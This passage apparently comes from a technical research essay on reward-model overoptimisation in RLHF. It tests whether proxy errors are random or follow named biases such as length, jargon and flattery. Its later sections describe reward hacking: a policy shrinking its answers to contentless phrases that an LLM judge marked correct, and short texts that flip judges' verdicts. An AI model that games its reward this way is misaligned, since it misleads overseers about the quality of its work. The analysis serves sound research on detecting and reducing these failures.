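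The error also depends on the gold reward. Far from the measurement, U returns to zero, so the error is −V. Multiplying U by exp(r²/ℓ²) would make the error at each point independent of the gold reward there. But this factor grows from 1.3 at half a correlation length to 55 at two correlation lengths, so it would change which outputs score highest.

### A proxy that cannot be overoptimised on average

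Although the example violates two assumptions of the random-field model, optimising U does no harm on average. U(x) is the expected value of V(x) given the data. An optimiser that chooses a point x* from the data alone has no further information about V, so

E[V(x*)] = E[U(x*)].

This holds for best-of-n, gradient ascent and any other optimisation method, however long it runs. If the expected proxy reward rises by 3, the expected gold reward also rises by 3. Uneven error is therefore not enough to cause overoptimisation.

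The guarantee holds because the posterior mean returns to the overall average where there are no data. The proxy is highest at the measured point if v = 2, but far away from it if v = −1, where it predicts only the average reward of 0. For the same reason, the gold reward in Aouad and colleagues' theory levels off instead of falling.

The guarantee does not hold if the prior is wrong. Suppose V averages 0, but the analyst assumes an average of 2, perhaps because all the examples so far were good. If the measurement gives 1, the proxy rises with distance from the measured point while the expected gold reward falls. One correlation length away, the proxy is 1.4 and the expected gold reward is 0.6. Two correlation lengths away, they are 1.9 and 0.1.

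A maximum-likelihood fit also lacks the guarantee, because it uses no prior. Bradley–Terry training is such a fit unless developers penalize large scores or weights. If the network could score every response separately, a response that won its only comparison would get an infinitely higher score than the loser, because widening the gap always makes the recorded choice more probable.

A simpler calculation shows how much damage unequal error can do. It has 10 familiar options and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, all with standard normal gold rewards. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar options and 5 for the unfamiliar ones. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each reward is the measurement itself.

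| Options considered | Expected proxy reward of the winner | Expected gold reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All 1,010 | 16.5 | 0.6 |

Here the gold reward falls by more than half while the proxy rises more than tenfold, even though all the errors are normal and independent of the gold reward. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean avoids this, because the posterior mean divides each familiar measurement by 1.01 and each unfamiliar one by 26. The winner is then usually a familiar option, and its expected gold reward stays at about 1.5.

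Aouad and colleagues cite a related result by Zhu and others (2023) that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood fit can fail, but one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

### Accurate on past data, wrong at the optimum

More data cannot correct a prior that rules out the truth. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a model that is accurate on past data but fails at the point it recommends. The winner's curse is the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

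In their example, an action t lies between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a maximum at t = 1 − ε, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over all actions, fits a straight line through the origin. The mean squared error is at most ε/3 times the square of the maximum outcome.

For ε = 0.01, the fitted line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. Its highest prediction is 99.5% of the maximum, at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero. If an optimiser raised t gradually, the predicted and true outcomes would rise together over the first 99% of the range, then the true outcome would fall to zero over the last 1%. Fitting another line to separate data would not reveal this error, because the two lines would be identical.

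Regularisation can make a model predict gains that don't exist, even if the model could represent the truth. Suppose refugees go to one of two towns, and each person's outcome is b times a characteristic x, whichever town they live in. If nearly all past refugees went to town B, it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, attributes half of the effect to each explanation. The resulting policy sends people with negative x to town A and predicts an average gain of about 0.20b, although the true gain is zero.

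This result is consistent with the guarantee for posterior means, which holds on average over every truth that the prior allows. The guarantee applies to ridge regression if the coefficients have a suitable normal prior, because ridge regression then computes a posterior mean. If x had mattered only in town B, the same policy would have gained 0.40b, and the average of the two cases is the predicted 0.20b. But a developer faces one set of human preferences, and the reward model can be wrong about them in the same direction each time it is retrained.

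Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement across 43 locations. They constructed the employment outcomes so that no policy could beat random placement, but standard methods still reported gains of about 60%. Stationary error could explain this result, because it also makes the selected option look better than it is. It could not explain the straight-line example, where the error is small almost everywhere and very large in one corner.

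### Reward models on a policy's new outputs

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that reward models have the same problem as the straight line. No network in the chosen family is likely to match human preferences exactly. Unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses would identify the network that best fits those responses, but a different network becomes the best fit as training changes the policy.

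High accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of accuracy after optimisation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also stresses. The practical reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, which may differ substantially from those in a benchmark.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that judge responses by writing text. It compares policies trained against two judges that reason before giving a verdict. With a judge trained for the task, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. With an untrained judge, it was 542 at the same step. On the usual Elo scale, the first policy at its peak would beat its later version about 85% of the time. In a separate comparison of judges saved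 at different stages of training, the most accurate judge on fixed data was not the best one to train against. But among judges that gave only a verdict, without reasoning, the trained one led throughout, so better training can also give a lasting advantage.

The decline also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

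A widening gap doesn't by itself show that errors are larger among the new outputs, because the gap also widens under the random-field model, where a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is error. Researchers could test this more directly by measuring the variance of the error, U − V, among the outputs of each saved version of the policy. If the gold reward and the error are both normal, exponential tilting shifts their averages but leaves their variances unchanged. Growth in the error's variance as the policy moves away from the training data would therefore be evidence against stationarity.

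The gap doesn't always widen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and an answer key showed whether it was. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This is roughly how a posterior mean should behave, except that the estimates were slightly low. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were correct or all eight were wrong. Such groups gave the policy almost no signal to learn from, so the optimisation pressure on the judge may have been weak.

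### Errors among the best responses

An optimiser concentrates on high-scoring responses, so errors there should matter more than errors elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much more. They rank responses by gold reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a function f convert each gold rank into a proxy score. They consider only functions that rearrange the ranks, so the distribution of scores stays the same. Exponential tilting then has the same KL divergence for every f, and its win rate against the starting policy is

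∫ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/λ) du / ∫ exp(u/λ) du, with u from 0 to 1,

where λ is the penalty strength. The exponential weight makes errors near u = 1 the most costly. The table applies the formula to proxies that reverse the order within part of the ranking.

| KL divergence in nats | No errors | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed | Lowest 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | 79% | 63% | 48% |
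| 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 55% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |

A proxy that misranks the lowest 90% of responses is harmful at first but almost perfect by 2.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the best responses. If the proxy reverses the order of the top share c, the win rate approaches 1 − c, because the response with the highest proxy score then has a gold rank of 1 − c. Reversing the top 10% lowers the win rate only slightly, from about 92.5% to 90%, and the proxy must reverse the top half to lose the whole gain.

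The calculation also assumes that responses of equal quality receive equal scores. A real reward model can give its highest score to a mediocre response, so the gold reward may fall much further even if the model misscores few responses.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and to act as the gold judge. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy could fall below 50%. In one example, two answers about a dangerous blood clot both scored 18 out of 20. A refined rubric separated them by requiring urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned.

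These accuracies don't establish that the error is larger for better responses, because stationary error could produce the same pattern if good responses are closer together in quality. If the gold rewards of two responses differ by one standard deviation of the error, independent normal errors leave them in the right order 76% of the time. If they differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the figure is 58%.

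Improving accuracy among good responses helped training. After GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four varied pairs of strong answers, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose to 47.9%. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. Refining with one pair of weaker answers raised the win rate only to 22.4%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

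### Retraining on the policy's outputs

If the error is large because the policy has moved away from the data, new data from the current policy should reduce it. In the single-measurement example, suppose someone also measures V two correlation lengths from the first point. The error variance drops from 0.98 to zero at the new point, and from 0.63 to 0.35 halfway between the two points. Two correlation lengths beyond the new point, it is still high, at 0.98.

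*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments with four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy. The gold standard was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and most proxies had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

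Training each reward model on all the data collected so far worked best, partly because this gave it more data. But models trained only on the latest round's preferences, with no increase in data, also avoided the collapse seen in the first round. This suggests that the source of the data matters as well as the amount.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold rewards after standardising them. In every round, the distributions became more similar at first and then diverged at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. This fits an error that grows with distance from the latest data, but it doesn't measure the error directly, because two reward models can have identical score distributions and still disagree about every response.

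A policy that has already been overoptimised is harder to repair. Restarting each round from the original policy gave the most reliable results. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

The new examples should resemble what the policy produces. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on health responses from either the policy's base model or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting policy had a win rate of 26.8% with the base model's responses and 22.4% with Gemini's. Combining the sources raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, unchanged.

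Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without new labels. For each response in a recorded pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then weight the pair by the product of the two ratios. If both responses have become 100 times more probable, the pair counts 10,000 times as much as before. They report better policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, their bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the starting policy. The method also can't supply human judgements about responses that nobody has compared.

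Other methods update the reward model during policy training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does so at every step, using groups of responses from the current policy. But frequent feedback may not be enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online algorithms "tank" after a number of batches, and that stopping them earlier or slowing their learning gives worse results than the paper's method.

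### Do uncertainty estimates track the error?

Developers could also try to predict where the error is large without correcting it. A common method trains several reward models with different random seeds or data and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the models' scores to detect unfamiliar responses. Developers can then optimise for the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

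If the average score were the correct posterior mean, maximising expected gold reward would require no penalty. A large enough penalty can compensate for a maximum-likelihood fit. In the example with 10 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar options, subtracting one standard deviation of the measurement error still leaves an unfamiliar option with the highest score, about 11.5. The penalty has to exceed about three standard deviations before a familiar option typically scores highest.

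Some Bayesian methods even favour responses whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes averaging over the uncertain reward from optimising against an unfavourable version of it. Suppose a response's reward is normal with mean μ and variance s². Averaging exp(reward/λ), the factor used in exponential tilting, gives an effective reward of μ + s²/(2λ). The corresponding robust calculation, which assumes an unfavourable reward, gives μ − s²/(2λ). So the same uncertainty estimate can push a policy towards unfamiliar responses or away from them.

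*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian linear model. On the RewardBench benchmark, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error for the upper and lower bounds was less than 0.01, but it counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds also score well. No method was best in every setting, and starting from a model already trained to predict rewards often mattered more than the choice of method.

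The Bayesian linear model in this comparison makes explicit how uncertainty depends on the data. For a response with embedding z, the uncertainty is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H adds up the products of embedding differences between the compared responses, plus a constant λ for every direction. Along a direction in which the compared responses never differed, uncertainty is |z|/√λ, so it grows in proportion to distance. If λ = 1 and the squared differences along a direction add up to 99, the uncertainty there is ten times smaller.

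Such uncertainty estimates can represent error that varies in size across inputs. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Bayesian reward models reduced overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling. But *RewardUQ* did not test its estimates during policy optimisation, when they matter most. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles missed errors far from the training data, where their members extrapolated in the same wrong way.

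Bayesian estimates are no safer if the model family excludes the truth. In the straight-line example of Bastani and colleagues, unlimited data would reduce the estimated uncertainty to zero for every action, including t = 1, where the prediction is wrong by almost the maximum.

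## Is the error spread evenly over all directions?

The best case for isotropy, the assumption that the error has no preferred direction, comes from neural networks that nobody has trained yet.

### Untrained networks

Each layer of a fully connected network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random from a normal distribution. In a very wide layer, each output is the sum of many small random contributions, so the network's values at any set of inputs are approximately jointly normal. Benning shows that, in the limit of infinite width, an untrained network is a Gaussian random function with mean zero. It is also isotropic in his wider sense, because rotating the inputs about the origin doesn't change its statistics.

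Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, give a short proof of the rotation property. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x, where x is the input and w holds the neuron's weights. After a rotation O of the input, it computes w · (Ox), which equals (Oᵀw) · x. Rotating the input therefore has the same effect as rotating the weights the opposite way. The weights are independent normal draws with equal variance, so rotation doesn't change their distribution. Averaging over all possible weights gives

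K(Ox, Oy) = K(x, y),

where K is the covariance function. Later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so they can't introduce a preferred direction among the inputs.

The same symmetry holds for the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how very wide networks learn when gradient descent takes tiny steps to reduce squared error. In that limit, the average prediction of many trained networks equals the prediction of a Gaussian process with this kernel. Rotating all the training inputs without changing their labels would rotate the learned function in the same way.

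Even an untrained network falls outside the narrow class that the random-field model assumes, because it isn't stationary. For a network with one hidden layer and a particular S-shaped nonlinearity, Benning gives the covariance

K(x, y) = arcsin( x · y / √((1 + |x|²)(1 + |y|²)) ).

The variance is zero at the origin, 0.52 at distance 1 and close to 1.57 far away. The values at two points in the same direction, at distances 3 and 30, have a correlation of 0.96, so a function that is too high at one point stays too high farther out. In a stationary field with a correlation length of a few units, values 27 units apart would be practically independent.

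### How training creates preferred directions

A symmetric training method doesn't guarantee a symmetric error, because the training data vary more in some directions than in others. In the Bayesian linear model described earlier, for example, uncertainty shrinks more along directions in which the compared responses often differed.

Ordinary networks also change their internal features during training. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory seems unable to describe this, because individual weights barely move in the infinite-width limit. They add that training in this regime often performs worse than standard methods. On CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset, the best Gaussian-process methods of the time were about 5% behind AlexNet, a 2012 network.

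A simple case shows how features form. Suppose the inputs are standard normal in 1,000 dimensions, the label depends only on the first coordinate, and the network's outputs are still close to zero. With squared error, the average gradient step for a first-layer neuron is then a weighted sum of the neuron's current weights and the first coordinate direction. The current weights point in a different random direction for each neuron, but the first coordinate direction is the same for all of them. If a neuron starts with a weight vector of length 1, the first coordinate accounts for about 0.1% of the squared length. Adding a vector of length 1 along that coordinate raises its share to about half.

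Networks gain a lot from this sensitivity, as *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020) shows by studying learners that lack it. The paper fits an isotropic kernel to target functions drawn from a Gaussian random field that varies along only some of the d input directions. With a common kernel that decays exponentially with distance, the mean squared error falls roughly as p^(−1/d), where p is the number of examples, regardless of how few directions matter. In ten dimensions, halving the error therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data even if the target depends on a single coordinate, while a learner that used only that coordinate would need twice as much.

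Paccolat and colleagues then studied classification where the labels depend on only one coordinate. They compressed the data along all the other coordinates by a factor λ. In many dimensions, mild compression multiplies the error rate by about λ^(−2/3), so halving distances along the irrelevant coordinates removes about 37% of the mistakes. Many researchers think deep networks perform a similar compression.

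A successful network's score therefore changes a lot along a few directions and little along the rest. The errors can be small if those few directions determine the gold reward. But if some of them were only correlated with good responses in the training data, the score changes most along directions that don't affect the gold reward.

### What a direction means for text

Nobody can rotate a sentence, so isotropy has to refer to a representation of the text. Reward models start from pretrained language models, which already have learned features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual construction. The language model converts the prompt and response into a feature vector z, and a newly added linear layer, the reward head, multiplies this vector by a list of weights w:

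U = w · z.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses using the policy's internal activations. Pairs with more similar activations in the deeper layers tended to have smaller differences in reward score. This is consistent with any reward that varies smoothly with the representation, whether or not it is isotropic, because the comparison ignores the direction in which two responses differ.

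In the space of z, the score changes only along the direction of w. If the gold reward is also linear, V = v · z, then the error is (w − v) · z, which changes only along w − v. A single error of this kind can't be the same in every direction, but isotropy is a property of the distribution the error is drawn from. It requires every direction of w − v to be equally likely.

If the error is spread evenly over all directions, two testable consequences follow. Nobody should be able to predict which changes to a response a reward model will overrate, and separately trained reward models should err in unrelated directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.016, so two such models would have almost no errors in common.

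There is a simple reason to expect otherwise. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 among the training responses, and the network's reading of quality contains noise as large as the variation in quality itself. With all quantities measured in standard deviations of quality or length, the best linear prediction of quality is

0.43 × (noisy quality reading) + 0.29 × length.

For new responses of the same kind, this formula is unbiased, and including length makes it more accurate. But if a policy learns to pad its answers, length stops indicating quality. Five standard deviations of padding add 1.4 to the score and nothing to the gold reward. The error grows steadily with padding instead of rising and falling as a random field does, and retraining on similar data would produce nearly the same coefficient for length.

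### Measured biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions contained the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They tested four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same preference data, and three commercial language models used as judges.

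The paper reports that models chose the list-formatted version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

A consistent shift is better evidence against isotropy than disagreement alone, since errors with no preferred direction also cause disagreement. If the error were as likely to lower the score of a vaguer answer as to raise it, it would weaken the relation between vagueness and preference but would not normally reverse it. Averaged over the five features, however, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. With about 100 human-judged pairs per feature, each human correlation is uncertain by about 0.1, but the gap between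 the averages is much larger.

The features differ a good deal. The most striking percentage, the rate at which reward models preferred lists, is not an error, because people preferred lists about as often and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models also chose flattering answers no more often than people did. Language-model judges chose them more often, in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for people.

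Language models often supply preference labels, so their bias toward sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, can pass into a reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward to preferences that a Gemma model expressed while following a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive coefficient. The paper also fits a version in which undesirable behaviours can't receive positive coefficients.

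Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to find where the biases came from. Annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The preference for jargon is slight, but in the controlled test the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did.

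Part of this amplification could come from the measurement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. A reward model that added 0.18 for jargon would correctly predict the annotators' preference rate, but if two answers differed only in jargon, it would score the one with jargon higher every time. A reward model's preference rate is therefore a reliable guide to the direction of an error but a poor guide to its size. An optimiser also selects whatever scores higher, so it can exploit a small but consistent advantage across many responses.

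Many of these directions are easy to describe. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures features such as the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspicious tendencies in one reward model from only 50 response pairs, including a preference for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues list response length, Markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences among the patterns that policies often exploit.

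### Correcting named directions

If a reward model's errors were spread evenly over all directions, correcting a few named features would achieve little, since removing the error along ten of 4,096 directions would remove about 0.24% of its variance. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward head, along directions associated with particular attributes. Across five reward models, the strongest version raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Language models trained with the edited reward models were also less wordy and sycophantic.

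These gains are hard to explain if the error is isotropic, but they don't measure how much of the total error lies along the edited directions, because the method chooses its edits to suit each dataset. A more direct test would regress the error, U − V, on length, formatting and a few other named features, using a large set of ordinary responses with both proxy and gold scores. If the error is isotropic, these features should explain little more of its variation than the same number of random directions.

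Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by fine-tuning the models on added pairs in which an annotator's chosen answer beat a rejected answer rewritten to exaggerate one of the features. This cut the average gap between the models' preference rates and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the original models had not favored more than people did.

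Correcting for one feature can also leave related features uncorrected. If long answers tend to have more headings, a policy can still gain reward under a length penalty by adding headings to a short answer. Developers therefore need to know which features occur together in the training data, as well as which one has the largest effect.

### What averaging several reward models removes

Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose m reward models have errors that are independent draws from the same isotropic field, each with variance σ_W² at every point. The variance of their sum is mσ_W², and dividing the sum by m divides the variance by m², so the average error has variance

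σ_W²/m.

The variance of the slopes falls in the same proportion. In the earlier example, the error had a third of the gold reward's correlation length, and only a tenth of each small uphill gain was gold reward. Averaging nine reward models would raise that share to a half. With enough models, the average score would approach the gold reward everywhere, even if the developer did not know where the errors were.

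Now suppose each model's error is the sum of a part common to all the models and an individual part. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ_W² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Adding models reduces only the second term. The table shows the expected gold reward from the best of 1,024 samples when the gold reward has standard deviation 1 and the errors have standard deviation 3. Choosing by the gold reward itself would give 3.25.

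| Reward models averaged | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 matters for large ensembles. At 0.5, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few models. The calculation keeps the other assumptions of the random-field model, so it leaves out shared errors, like the length error above, that grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

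*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found evidence of both individual and shared errors. Optimising a policy for one reward model did not improve its reward according to another model trained on the same data, so a substantial part of the error was specific to each model. Ensembles also outperformed single reward models. But ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately with different random seeds than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Models that share a pretraining run apparently share errors that averaging can't remove.

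Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared some mistakes, as we would expect if part of the shared error comes from the preference data. If annotators slightly favour jargon, nine networks trained on their choices can all learn to favour it too, whatever their starting weights.

Later work traces another part of the error to the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to various prompts and compared which kinds of words received the highest and lowest scores. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma. The differences also appeared in the base models' word probabilities, and they persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

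Combining Llama and Gemma reward models should therefore cancel some inherited preferences, but not those that both families learn from the same labels. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the average preference for jargon and vagueness across reward models from both families was still well above the human level.

The ensembles that need the least compute have members that share the most. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier methods, describes ensembles in which one language model feeds several linear reward heads. All the heads use the same features, so they can disagree only about how to weight them. Ensembles whose members also make small adjustments inside the network were more effective against reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

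Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement also miss shared errors, and an attack that exploits one can work on every member of the ensemble. A developer can't detect shared errors from how closely the reward models agree either, because the covariance of two models' scores is σ_V² + ρσ_W², where the first term comes from the gold reward and the second from the shared error. If σ_V = σ_W = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation would be the same if the errors were independent and had a third of the variance. Separating the two cases requires a gold standard that doesn't share the error, such as careful human judgements of the same responses.

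## Can an optimiser find errors that random sampling would almost never meet?

Automated search can find nonsensical responses that a reward model scores above good ones, though such responses hardly ever appear in ordinary samples. Random noise in a space with many dimensions also has extremes that search can find but that rarely turn up in samples, so finding these responses doesn't rule out that the errors resemble random noise.

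### Extremes in an isotropic field

Let the outputs be the points x at distance 1 from the origin in 1,000 dimensions, and let the error be

f(x) = g · x,

where g is a list of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers. This is the random linear function from earlier, whose statistics stay the same under rotation. On the sphere, the error at any point chosen in advance is normal with mean zero and variance 1, so no location is special either.

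The largest error among a million random points is about 4.9. The largest error on the whole sphere is about √1000, or 32, which is the length of g, and it lies in the direction of g. Random sampling would need roughly 10⁶⁴ points to find an error half that large. An optimiser that can measure the error needs only 1,000 measurements, one along each axis, to find every entry of g, or just one measurement if it can also compute the gradient.

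An error of 32 standard deviations is compatible with the Gaussian assumption because that assumption concerns points chosen without looking at the field. In the stationary field with squared-exponential covariance, one gradient step in 1,000 dimensions similarly took the proxy 15 standard deviations above its mean.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone found by searching for ways to make a model fail, so their existence is not evidence against isotropy.

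### Three tests

Stronger evidence would be a text that receives an inflated score on many prompts. If the prompts lie many correlation lengths apart, their errors are independent, so a text that the reward model overrates on one prompt has an expected error of zero on the next. The highest average error among a million texts, each tried on 1,000 prompts, would be only 4.9/√1000, or 0.15 standard deviations. This test is less conclusive if the reward model represents a response in nearly the same way whatever the prompt, because one peak of the field could then inflate the response's score on every prompt.

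The transfer test measures whether an attack on one reward model also works on another trained separately. Two independent draws of g are almost at right angles, so the worst input for one model has an error of about 1 on the other, with either sign equally likely. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the expected error on the second model at that input is 0.1 × 32, or 3.2. Search therefore makes even a slight correlation visible. Transfer shows that the errors have a common source, although the common part could itself be isotropic.

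The naming test is whether the errors match a feature that people can describe. It bears most directly on isotropy, because a few directions named in advance should account for hardly any of an isotropic error. A match is stronger evidence if the feature was named in advance or confirmed on new data, because people can find a description for almost any oddity once they have seen it.

### Empty answers that judges accept

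The work in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run. A language model with 72 billion parameters was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response was correct. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that announce a solution without giving one, yet the judge kept marking them correct.

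They then tested ten responses without content, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, on ten existing judges using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each of five judges accepted these responses, averaged over the ten responses.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 62% | 88% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66% | 77% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
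| GPT-4o | 10% | 20% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-o1 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 26% | 28% |

These results are strong evidence on the prompt test. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. If errors were independent across questions, the same few responses would not succeed on most questions.

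The evidence from the transfer test is mixed. Judges from four developers accepted some of the responses, which suggests a shared weakness, but their acceptance rates differed greatly. Claude 4 accepted a blank response to 58% of the MATH questions, while GPT-o1 accepted one for 9%. Claude 4 accepted no blank responses to the Multi-subject questions.

The ten responses are also easy to describe, although the failed training run had suggested the description. The description did predict something new, because Llama-3-70B also accepted translations of one phrase into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish 31% to 93% of the time, depending on the language and the questions. A phrase with a similar embedding to one of the ten also fooled GPT-4o on 16% of the GSM8K questions. This result is weaker evidence, since a random field with a correlation length would also give neighbouring phrases similar errors.

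The judge's error depended on more than the response. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's input, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning. Repeated verdicts from one judge can't cancel an error that it makes each time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the rate for the 72-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 13% to 40% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

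*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the hand-picked responses with an automated search for short, fluent texts that change a judge's verdict from no to yes and that a policy might plausibly write during training. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the texts the search found reversed more than 90% of the judge's correct rejections.

That figure is less informative about isotropy than it looks, because it counts a question as a success if any text in the collection works on it. One collection contained 936 texts. If each text had an independent 0.25% chance of success on each question, about 90% of the questions would have at least one success. The results for single texts are better evidence on the prompt test. The median text reversed 30% of correct rejections, and one ordinary word of agreement reversed between 50% and 87%, depending on the questions.

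These rates apply when the text replaces the whole response. When Li and colleagues appended the texts to an incorrect solution, the average success rate was 58% for one specialised judge, 28% for a small Llama model and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The texts also transferred from a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters to a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion. On that model's scale of 1 to 5, the share of bad responses scoring at least 4 rose from 38% to 81%. Both models are from the same family, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared error than transfer between families would be.

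Li and colleagues also report that successful texts move a judge's internal state in similar directions, against the direction that separates "no" from "yes". This is little evidence for or against isotropy, because the verdict depends only on the state's position along that direction, so any text that changes the verdict must move the state that way.

### Attacks on reward models that give scores

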